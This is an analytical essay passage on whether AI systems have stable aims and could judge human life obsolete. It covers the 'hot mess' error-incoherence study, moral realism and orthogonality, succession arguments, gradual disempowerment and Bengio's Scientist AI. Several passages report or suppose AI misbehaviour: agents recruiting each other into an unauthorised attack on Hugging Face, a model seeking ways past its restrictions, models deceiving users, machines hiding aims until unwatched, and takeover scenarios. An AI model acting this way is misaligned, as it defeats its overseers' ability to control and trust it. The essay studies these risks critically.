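Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the correct answer is 0, and four models each answer four times:

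| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 4, −4, 4, −4 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 5, 3, 5, 3 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 6% |
| 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The first two models are equally wrong, but one makes the same mistake every time and the other makes opposite mistakes that cancel out. The last two rows show why we should be careful with this measure. The model that answers 2, 0, 2, 0 is far more accurate than the one that answers 5, 3, 5, 3, yet its error-incoherence is eight times as high because it has less bias and the same variance.

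Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probability a model gives each option, and for software, they checked which automatic tests the repaired program passed.

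The clearest result was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, they stayed about as inconsistent or became more so, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, small networks of different sizes were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error).

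Allowing a model more reasoning made its errors slightly more consistent, except with Claude Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the result about long reasoning, just as a student given three hours for an exam instead of one can check more of her answers but may still ramble most on the questions where she is lost. Averaging several attempts helped more, and in theory averaging ten cuts the variance to a tenth, but an agent can't do this with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

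Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for models whose training rewards the wrong thing. Those models could become very consistent at doing what nobody intended, as Wiener's bottle factory did.

### Does a scattered error mean a scattered goal?

Most of the questions in the study tested whether models could find an answer, so the models' errors are mainly evidence of their ability rather than their aims. Similarly, an archer's arrows may land all around the target because her hands shake, not because she keeps changing her mind about what to aim at. If they all land a foot to the left, her sight may be bent. The arrows alone don't show what she wants to hit in either case.

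One criticism in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) is that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would hardly make any errors and could be extremely good at pursuing a goal, yet nearly all of its error would count as "incoherent". By the same measure, a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer would be perfectly coherent.

In the discussion, Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would still be much safer than one whose errors were mostly bias, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between copies and from one occasion to the next. This would be reassuring if we knew that the errors came from pursuing wrong goals, but a model with one fixed goal could also make varied errors by pursuing it unreliably.

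RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagreed about a machine that hides its aims until it can act on them. RobertM complained that the paper more or less assumes no such machine will exist. Sohl-Dickstein said the machine's errors would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about something people didn't want. RobertM told another commenter that such a machine would look friendly but incoherent while people were measuring it. This is true of any test that doesn't include the situation the machine is waiting for.

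A commenter added that variation is sometimes the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock soon loses, so an expert plays unpredictably while always trying to win.

The result about longer reasoning is also less certain than it looks. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that it may reflect the questions rather than the models. On some questions, only one option may have a short, plausible argument for it, while several have long ones. Short attempts would then agree more often than long ones, whoever was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the result but argues that the measure combines different kinds of failure, which have different causes and remedies.

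RobertM points out that in Google's Gemma 3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of questions and slightly less consistent errors on the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein replied that intelligence and inconsistent errors clearly went together in two of the study's three settings. Those two are the toy networks and the survey of people's impressions, but the evidence for real language models is mixed.

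One problem with the survey, as a reader of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* noted, is that cleverer things act in a wider range of situations, so they behave in more varied ways and look less coherent. An amoeba does too few different things to look incoherent. A commenter on RobertM's post says Google became less coherent as it became more capable, which is plausible, but Google also became much more powerful. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* includes a similar reply about humans, who sabotage themselves all the time but still decide what happens to gorillas.

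One of the researchers, replying to RobertM, agreed that the word "coherence" was confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team revised, but defended the paper. The paper's revised version uses "error-incoherence" to make clear that the measure applies only to mistakes.

In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents joined the same unauthorised project, which gives some reason to doubt that failures on long, difficult tasks will usually be scattered. The agents recruited one another, so their failures are not independent results. But the attack shows that agents can make each other's failures more consistent, which asking one model the same question 30 times would not reveal.

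### How the results fit together

A single model could show coherent preferences, incoherent values and inconsistent errors, the three main results, without changing at all. Suppose it always ranks saving a child above a new library, and a new library above a parrot. Most triples from a list of 500 outcomes are as easy to rank as this one, so the model will rarely form a cycle. On a ladder, we compare seven slightly different libraries with a bus route that the model values about as much, and small differences in wording can change its choice. If we ask it a hard physics question 30 times, it may give four different answers.

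The findings about size can also all be true. Mazeika and colleagues' models ranged from very weak to the best of early 2025, so better understanding alone could make their choices more regular. The GPT-5.4 models may all understand the questions well enough that differences in their training matter more than size. On hard problems, consistent errors can fall faster than inconsistent ones as models get larger.

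Larger models therefore seem to have more stable preferences between clearly different outcomes. It is much less certain whether they also have more stable aims when they act, because most of these tests only required them to answer questions. Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness comes closer to testing this, but it tests whether a model works towards a goal someone gave it. A better experiment would let an agent work for weeks on many different jobs, with chances to advance an outcome it had said it preferred, and check whether it kept taking them.

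### Stable aims and chosen aims

Even a model that passed that test might have no self-direction. The lamp robot's choices fit one goal perfectly, but its programmer wrote that goal. Language models' preferences may similarly come from their training. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have increasingly similar utilities, and suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If each model were choosing its own ends, we might expect those ends to differ more.

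Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to evaluate futures in which one of their preferences had reversed. Larger models rated the reversal of their strong preferences more negatively. This resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity, but it is only a stated preference, and Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values. A preference for keeping one's aims is also close to the opposite of self-direction, which sometimes requires giving up an aim.

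A lawyer who decides after 20 years that her work was never worth doing and trains as a nurse has greatly changed her preferences. If we compared only her choices before and after, we might call her incoherent. To see that she had adopted a new aim, we would need to know why she gave up the old one, and whether she kept nursing when a law firm offered her twice the pay a few years later.

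## Would such a machine judge human ways of life obsolete?

A machine would need a standard before it could judge human ways of life obsolete, just as a lawyer who retrains as a nurse judges her old career by some standard, perhaps how much good it did anyone. We call typewriters obsolete because they are for producing text, and computers do that better. It is much less clear what a village, a marriage or a religion is for, so anyone who calls one of them obsolete must already have a view about what matters.

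A machine might judge human ways of life obsolete because it had discovered moral truths, or because it valued intelligence or efficiency above everything else. People could also lose their place in the world without any such judgment, if they were in the way of something the machine was doing or if competition left them with nothing to do.

### A machine that discovers what is good

Suppose the machine works out what is morally right and turns against us as a result. Four things have to be true for this to happen:

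1. There are objective moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks about them. This is moral realism.
2. A sufficiently intelligent machine can find out what they are.
3. Knowing what is right moves the machine to do it. Moral internalism is the general view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
4. The moral truth counts against human beings, or at least against how they live.

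In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the first three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that they are all true. Without the fourth, they are grounds for hope, since a machine that knew what was right and cared about it should give up a harmful goal.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon express a hope of this kind in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They say the usual case for AI risk has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think these premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine beyond human control would need *general* intelligence, which in people includes the ability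 to reconsider their goals. The second premise is true of *instrumental* intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a given goal. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, and general intelligence to a general, who keeps asking which battles are worth fighting.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories, this machine works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it never considers that some things are more important than winning at Go. They ask why its thinking should stop there, since a machine that can think beyond the game about its off switch should also be able to think about its goal.

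Häggström replies that the machine can have all these thoughts without accepting them. Intelligence includes rejecting false claims, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then it is false that killing people is bad when it doesn't affect the number of wins. If "bad" means "causes suffering" or "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that killing is bad and carry on, because it cares only about Go.

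The machine could also ask whether it should have a different goal, but goal-content integrity normally gives it a reason to keep its current one. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger machine captures one that wants paperclips. The captor offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the prisoner adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the prisoner refuses. The prisoner changes its goal only because doing so will leave more paperclips in existence.

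The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that saw this would never have had making paperclips as its only goal. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent mind can have such a fixed goal.

Häggström seems right that a machine with one fixed goal could be intelligent enough to be dangerous without giving that goal up. But Müller and Cannon have a point about machines whose goals are less simple. People reconsider their aims partly because they have several and can judge one by another. Some language models also choose as though they had several rankings of preferences, so they may have more basis for reconsidering their goals than the Go machine does. Häggström thinks human flexibility about goals comes from confusion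 about what we want. His closest human example of a mind with one clear goal is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers that covers two of the premises. Among specialists in the nature of morality, about 65 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

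Even the strongest version of internalism offers little protection. An internalist can accept that a professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong and have no inclination to avoid cruelty. She will say that the professor doesn't *sincerely* judge cruelty to be wrong, and only uses the words as other people do. Likewise, if a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that the machine didn't mean what it said.

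If a machine can know every argument in ethics without caring about any of them, it can also read a perfect proof that humanity should end, yet do nothing about it.

The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, has a more practical argument for expecting intelligent machines to be moral. He suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, engineers might find it hard to build a very capable machine with no moral sense. Dung replies that such a machine would have moral ability, but the danger depends on its goals. He points out that engineers can already train large models to pursue almost any score, and that some programs move in circles indefinitely because doing so collects points. He leaves open whether this would also hold for a superintelligence,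 which would have much wider abilities.

### Have current models found the good?

In 2026, some people began to argue that this was no longer hypothetical. In *Is there a natural abstraction of good?*, a written debate with Alfour, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (known as davidad) argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading language models grasped what it means to be good, instead of merely mirroring human values. A natural abstraction is a concept that any capable learner would arrive at because of how the world is organised, as "tree" might be. Dalrymple accepts that strategic skill and moral skill are separable in principle, but he thinks the most efficient way to acquire strategic skill is to learn nearly all human concepts and correct them, including "good". Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, reports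 that Dalrymple now thinks language models scaled up to superintelligence would be unlikely to kill everyone.

Gabriel Alfour, his opponent in the debate, doubts that anyone, human or machine, has discovered such a concept. He says that someone who had found it should be able to tell us which constitutions are better, or what to do about abortion. Davidad replied that abortion has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks, but extremely severe weight once the fetus could survive outside the womb. Alfour objected that many people do see moral weight in the first few weeks, and that most babies couldn't survive without their parents either, and the two did not reach agreement.

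Davidad's evidence is hard for anyone else to check. He says his confidence returned mainly because of conversations with the models. He thinks question-and-answer tests don't capture their goodness at all, but that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. Alfour replies that models give contradictory answers depending on how people ask, and that what users get out of them often reflects their own psychology. Companies also train models to sound decent, so we would expect impressive conversations about ethics whether or not the models had discovered anything.

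Davidad concedes that models still often try to deceive their users. He compares them to a student who understands calculus but makes mistakes in the exam, and who will improve with practice. He may be right, but the comparison doesn't seem to fit the attack on Hugging Face, which many of the agents joined despite recognising that it was unethical. If models do know what is good, as he claims, the attack is evidence that this knowledge is not enough to make them act on it.

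### What the moral truth might be

If a machine found out what was right and acted on it, what it did would depend on which moral theory is true.

Häggström takes the grimmest case from Bostrom. Suppose pleasure is the only good and everyone ought to create as much of it as possible. A machine that acted on this would turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would take them apart too. In case people could still choose the machine's values, Bostrom suggested having it convert almost the whole accessible universe but leave the Milky Way to us. With a hundred billion other galaxies available, this would sacrifice only about a billionth of one percent of the pleasure, but a machine that aimed only to maximize the total would convert the Milky Way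 as well.

Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments for human extinction, for example within an evolutionary framework. They don't endorse this conclusion, and they add that reaching it might not involve harming any humans.

But other moral theories protect people. If it is wrong to kill someone who wants to live, however much good would come of it, a machine that knew this would not kill us, and might restrain another machine that didn't know it. A moral machine could also condemn particular ways of life while valuing the people who live them. Abolitionists thought slave owners' way of life was indefensible, but they didn't conclude that slave owners should die. The machine might want us to close factory farms, for example.

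Nobody knows whether the moral truth, if there is one, would favour humans. Most moral theories people take seriously give great weight to human lives, so discovering that truth seems at least as likely to save us as to condemn us.

### A machine that ranks people by their intelligence

A machine that valued intelligence above everything else could rank humans low even if there were no objective morality. So far, only human writers have welcomed such a ranking.

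In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent robots as humanity's children. He expected them to work for us for a while and then leave to seek their own fortunes, while we faded away like aged parents. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicts a war over whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects with godlike abilities. The Cosmists consider building them humanity's destiny, even at the risk of extinction, while the Terrans want to stop the Cosmists because artilects might exterminate people as we exterminate pests. Land wrote in "Meltdown" (1994) that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and he thinks intelligence is the only end that lasts.

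Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the modern study of training by reward, gave a four-step argument for succession in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

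Sutton predicts that power will inevitably pass to AI or to people whom AI has enhanced. To judge whether that would be good, he asks us to take "the point of view of the universe". Plants, animals and people copy themselves without understanding how they work. Machines that design other machines would understand what they were making and could improve it much faster. He counts this as the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and says we should be proud of bringing it about. In *The future of AI*, the summary of a talk, he says we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also warned against keeping AI agents in an inferior position.

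The prediction is less certain than Sutton suggests. Countries with no common government have agreed to ban dangerous things, such as the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Intelligence also brings power only to those who want it or who work for someone who does. Few physicists run countries, for example, though physicists are very intelligent. Sutton could reply that humans control the fate of gorillas because humans are cleverer, and that is part of the reason, along with the fact that humans wanted the gorillas' land.

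Sutton's value judgement is weaker still, because the universe has no point of view. When he takes its side, he is giving his own view of what is impressive. Patel pressed him on whether we should feel comfortable about successors just because they are our offspring. Patel said that the Nazis were human, and that people would be right to worry if they expected the next generation to be Nazis. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls states or nuclear weapons, and that humanity's record is fairly bad. He also warned against feeling entitled to control the future because we were here first.

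Patel compared AI to children. Parents shouldn't plan their children's careers, but they can raise them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel didn't think so, but said we can still give children a good education. Sutton then said that change should be voluntary, not imposed. This concedes much more than he seems to have noticed, because most people would refuse to hand over their future to machines, and succession on his terms probably couldn't get the consent it would need. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell mentions people who would like AI to replace humanity, and offers his audience a vote on it.

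A deeper mistake is to treat people as things that have a function. Typewriters became obsolete because people wanted them only for what they produced. People don't value friends that way, and they don't discard one when they meet someone funnier. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, yet people still play, because beating the best possible opponent was never their only reason for playing. If being less capable made a life worthless, the lives of babies and people with dementia would be worthless too, and each machine would become worthless once a more capable one was built.

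Efficiency is no better as a standard, since it only compares what goes in with what comes out. A string quartet needs as many players as it did 200 years ago. We can call that inefficient only if we think the point of a quartet is to produce music with as few people as possible.

*Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are entitled to protect their lives and their descendants even if someone proves that something else would be "more optimal". A reader asked whether the founders of AI companies could then ignore the post's argument and protect their businesses in the same way. They couldn't do so fairly, because building humanity's replacement, unlike defending a family home, takes away other people's freedom to live as they like.

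None of these replies would stop a machine that valued intelligence above everything from judging human ways of life obsolete. Like a machine that wants paperclips, it could hold that preference without making a mistake. But intelligence doesn't seem to produce the preference by itself, so someone would have to build it in or training would have to produce it. De Garis's Cosmists, if they exist, might build it in deliberately.

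### A machine that judges nothing

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could destroy us as casually as people spray ants in a kitchen. Agar quotes him as saying that it wouldn't love or hate us, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

A machine could destroy human ways of life without judging them obsolete or having any theory of value. It would need a goal that always benefits from more matter, energy or safety from interference. It would also have to care too little about people to spare them and be able to overpower them. Instrumental convergence explains why many different goals might lead a machine to do this, though a goal such as fetching milk quickly would not.

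Agar accepts that we don't yet know how to control a superintelligence, but thinks we can expect to learn. He sees the problem as more like making a battery that drives a car 600 kilometres than like bringing back a live *Tyrannosaurus*. Nobody had made such a battery when he wrote in 2016, but engineers knew roughly where the answer would come from.

His reason is that machines will acquire agency slowly. Tasks that people find hard, such as planning several moves ahead in chess, turned out to be easy for computers, while making a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house proved very difficult. Animals evolved their ability to think and their ability to act together, whereas people built computers as tools and supplied the agency themselves. So he expects the first machines with aims of their own to be clumsy, and their bad aims to be easy to spot. Suppose a system that studies the causes of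 cancer decides to give people cancer. It would know all about tobacco and sunbeds, but not how people react when a computer suddenly recommends them. Its engineers would notice and rewrite the program.

Agar also expects many machines to develop side by side. If one turned against people, the others would restrain it, as human communities restrain their dangerous members.

The events of 2026 support him on one point. OpenAI noticed its long-running model looking for ways past its restrictions and trained it further, so people did get a second attempt. But the attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence against the hope that agents will restrain each other, because the agents involved recruited each other instead. They were also skilled at breaking into computers.

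The comparison with batteries has another weakness. A battery that loses its charge too soon will show the same fault every time someone tests it. But if engineers train an agent by penalising the bad behaviour they see, it may learn to behave well or to misbehave only when nobody is looking. Early mistakes are useful only if they are typical of later ones, so Agar's argument works best for machines that improve slowly and can't tell when someone is testing them.

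### When nobody decides

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any machine turning against them. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and films and songs need people to make them. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people, who will also have less power to make them do so.

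Suppose two accountancy firms compete for the same clients, and each spends $100 on staff for every set of accounts. One replaces most of its staff with AI and cuts the cost to $60. Its rival is fond of its accountants and keeps them, but clients leave for the cheaper firm, and after a few years the rival has to do the same or close. Nobody in either firm thinks accountants are worthless, and the AI, which does only what its users ask, has no opinion about them.

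A similar change could affect governments. A state that gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages could lose 40 percent of its income if half its workers went on strike, so it has to listen to them. If AI did most of the work and wage taxes brought in only 10 percent, the same strike would cost the state 5 percent. States that get most of their revenue from oil are a rough precedent, since they can often ignore their citizens.

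Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce each other. Companies that relied on AI could use their wealth to influence laws, and weaker governments would be less able to protect workers. Each step might look reasonable to the people who took it, but by the time they wanted to reverse these changes, they might no longer have the power.

This is close to what Butler imagined in 1863, except that his machines still needed people and so treated them as well as people treat horses. But as tractors and cars replaced horses, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. It fell because people stopped needing the animals for work, not because they hated them.

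Critics can reply that humans, unlike horses, can own companies and vote. A retired teacher lives on her pension without working, and nobody considers her powerless. If most people owned shares in the companies that used AI, they could become richer as their jobs disappeared. But ownership and votes are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them. The teacher's society still depends on millions of workers, including her children, and we don't know how well her rights would hold up if it no longer needed them.

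Another objection is that people could have AI advisers that served their interests, warned them of the danger and helped them to vote, bargain and organise against it. This might be the best defence available, but advising people one at a time doesn't solve the problem. The adviser to the kinder accountancy firm would have to tell it that keeping its staff would ruin it. Only a rule binding both firms would help, so the advisers would have to help people agree on one.

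Agar's argument about second attempts also has some force here, because a slow process gives people time to notice it and respond. But they would have to act while companies and governments still needed them. People may still want other people to teach their children, cut their hair or sing to them. No one knows how many jobs that would preserve, and having a job would not necessarily give people political power.

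The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe is plausible because weaker versions of it have already happened to particular groups of workers. It's much less certain that it could happen to nearly everyone at once, or that people would fail to stop it.

### How much will is needed

These ways of losing our place require very different things of a machine:

| How people lose their place | Wanting | Choosing | Persisting | Setting its own ends | Does the machine judge people obsolete? |
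|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine discovers a moral truth that counts against them | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people resist | Yes | Yes |
| It values intelligence or efficiency above all else | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people resist | Only if nobody gave it that value | Yes |
| People are in its way | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people resist | No | No |
| Competition removes their role | No | Yes, within each job | No more than each job takes | No | No |

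The verdict people fear, that human ways of life are obsolete, would require the most self-direction from a machine. A machine that began with some other goal would have to reject it for a better one, then hold to the new goal while people tried to stop it. Frankfurt's test requires this kind of self-direction, and nobody has clearly observed it in an AI system. A machine trained to value intelligence would need less, but it would be enforcing a human being's verdict on humanity instead of its own.

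To displace human ways of life through indifference, a machine would need only an aim, the ability to choose and enough persistence, which is roughly what companies want in an agent that can work alone for weeks. Displacing those ways of life through competition would require even less, because AI that did each job as its user asked would be enough.

An outcome that needs less to happen isn't necessarily more likely. Governments might regulate competition well yet fail to control a single dangerous machine. The outcomes also differ, since disempowered people might live comfortably for generations, like Butler's horses, whereas a machine that wanted their atoms would kill them. But if engineers managed to build AI with no aims of its own, only the last case in the table would remain possible, because the wants that drive competition belong to customers, shareholders and governments.

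## Can intelligence be built without a will?

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, thinks people could build a machine that understands the world extremely well without wanting anything. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call this machine a Scientist AI. They model it on an idealised theoretical scientist, who thinks up explanations and works out how likely each one is but never tries to change anything.

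### The parts of an agent

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each of which comes in degrees. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it. *Affordances* are the things a system can do in the world, so a completely paralysed person has none, however clever they are. *Goal-directedness* is preferring some outcomes to others. They argue that a machine needs all three to escape human control, and that removing any one would remove most of the danger. The Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it would have almost no affordances because it could only answer questions with probabilities.

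A chess program has no reason to favor winning over losing until a programmer gives it a goal, and the programmer could equally make losing the goal. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a goal is an arbitrary choice between an aim and its opposite. They add that a system can't keep pursuing the same goal without a lasting internal state that keeps track of this choice.

Prediction doesn't require such a choice. Suppose a program estimates the probability of a fracture from X-rays. If its training rewards only matching the evidence, it has no preference between broken bones and whole ones. If engineers give fractures double weight, its answers will lean towards "fracture", and Bengio and colleagues would count that as a preference. By the same standard, a language model that has only learned to predict text has no goal, but it usually acquires one when companies train it to follow instructions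 and give answers that people like.

A machine can have a goal without a lasting state, so removing that state offers only limited protection. A chess program could erase its memory after every move and still play to win, because the preference is in its code. A neural network could similarly hold a preference in the numbers set by training. The Scientist AI would start afresh with each question, which would make long schemes harder, but whether it had a goal would depend on its training.

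### A machine that only estimates

The Scientist AI would have a world model, which proposes theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight in proportion to:

*2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true*

Suppose the fish in a lake have died. The theory that a factory poisoned them takes 10 bits to state, and the theory that a heatwave killed them takes 12. (Real theories would be much longer.) The factory theory is two bits shorter, so it starts with four times the weight. But the water samples had a probability of 0.1 if the factory was to blame and 0.6 if the heatwave was. The weights are now 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 for the factory and 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 for the heatwave.

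Someone then asks whether new fish would survive next summer if the factory closed. The factory theory gives this a probability of 0.9 and the heatwave theory gives it 0.3, so the answer is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. Given these theories and data, no other answer is correct. A machine that wanted the factory closed could give a higher figure, but that figure would be less accurate.

Working this out exactly for every possible theory would take far too much computation, so a neural network would have to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computation, making answers that serve some hidden aim less likely. If they are right, extra processing power would make this kind of machine safer, whereas people fear that it makes machines in general more dangerous.

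Most of the data would come from people, who have goals and express them in what they write. The designers therefore want to separate what someone said from what is true. If an angler posted that the factory killed the fish, the data would record as fact only that the angler wrote this, and the machine would estimate whether the claim was true. Likewise, the machine would try to explain a story about a robot that fears being switched off, rather than imitate it.

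### How a goal could get in

Even if a machine only makes predictions, training that rewards accuracy could favor changing the world to make those predictions come true. Suppose several versions of a system forecast how many people will visit a museum each day, and engineers keep the most accurate one. If one version's advice led the museum to close, that version could then forecast zero visitors every day and always be right.

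Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require that training use a fixed set of data and never favour a version of the system because of what happened when people used its answers. They call this consequence invariance. The system may still predict the effects of its own answers, as long as training doesn't reward it for causing any of them.

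They illustrate the idea with a point that moves left or right along a line according to the system's forecasts. If the system forecasts a 70 percent chance of a move right, the point moves right 70 percent of the time. A system that wanted the point to end up at +5 would forecast "right" whenever the point was below 5, including at 3 and −3. But a system with no preference between left and right must make mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions. If it leans towards "right" at 3, it must lean towards "left" at −3, which tends to move the point away from +5.

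Such a system could still steer the point to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and some real goals might be of this kind. For example, a machine could work to keep two political parties evenly matched without favouring either.

Their main theorem limits how likely training is to produce a dangerous system by accident:

*probability of a dangerous system ≤ C × R*

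Suppose we group untrained systems by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous system would be at most one in a million.

They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a system has to misjudge 100 moments in conversations with each of 100 people. If one system in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 of them. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because a goal would make the errors depend on each other. For example, someone who dislikes tourists can give 10,000 of them wrong directions for that one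 reason.

The theorem therefore depends on how often training produces a system with such a reason. It follows almost immediately from the assumption that *C* is limited, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. They argue that *C* is small because training never rewards consequences, and so does not directly favor the dangerous systems. This is a sensible way to remove one source of goals, but only experiments can show whether others remain.

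### What exists so far

In spring 2024, Bengio began the work that became LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. By late 2026, LawZero had published a design and a formal safety argument, but neither of the two main papers reports a trained Scientist AI. The 2026 paper lists what a program for separating claims from facts must do, but it doesn't provide a finished program and leaves the experiments to future work. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues said researchers had tried the proposed methods for weighing theories only on fairly short theories in particular fields.

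LawZero has also published an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence it had been processing at the time. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to safety because a model might recognise signs that it is in training, but the experiment doesn't test whether a machine can be intelligent without goals.

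A proper test may now be affordable. In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale. LawZero also reports that Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million.

### When someone carries out the plan

Even if a question-answering machine has no goals, its user can supply one. A company could ask it, "What would a very capable agent do next to double our profits?" A short program could carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Repeating this thousands of times would produce an agent with an aim, a way of choosing actions and persistence. It would also have a memory, since each question could include everything that had happened so far.

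The plans could also contain aims that nobody asked for. If profits depend on a project that regulators might stop, a good plan may include keeping regulators away from it. This is instrumental convergence again, except that the machine writing the plan needn't want anything.

Bengio and colleagues accept both points. They say in the 2025 paper that a user could, deliberately or not, turn a Scientist AI into an agent by questioning it repeatedly, and that asking it for plans could bring back dangerous intermediate goals. They propose that another copy of the system estimate the harm an answer might do before anyone receives it, and say that laws would also be necessary. They also argue that any goals should be written in ordinary program code, where people can read them, rather than in a neural network. That would help with the goal of doubling profits, but much less with step 43 of a plan,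 whose purpose may be hard to see.

If this objection is right, it supports the view that will is separate from intelligence. A few lines of code could turn a machine that wants nothing into one that behaves as if it wants something, and removing those lines would turn it back. But because adding a will takes so little code, it is hard to keep out of machines.

### Choosing what to compute

A more fundamental objection is that a machine can't become very intelligent without making choices. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that systems that act will be both more intelligent and more useful than systems that only advise. An intelligent system has to decide which data to learn from, which ideas to pursue and when to stop thinking. Gwern regards these decisions as actions too, and expects a system that learns to make them well to outperform one that doesn't.

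A doctor diagnosing an illness can't order every test, and needs some idea of what matters to choose which ones are worth doing. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that look for information before they answer. Its design separates the system's current estimates, what each search or question could reveal, and which final outcomes matter. Unless the system represents which outcomes matter, it has no basis for choosing which uncertainty to reduce.

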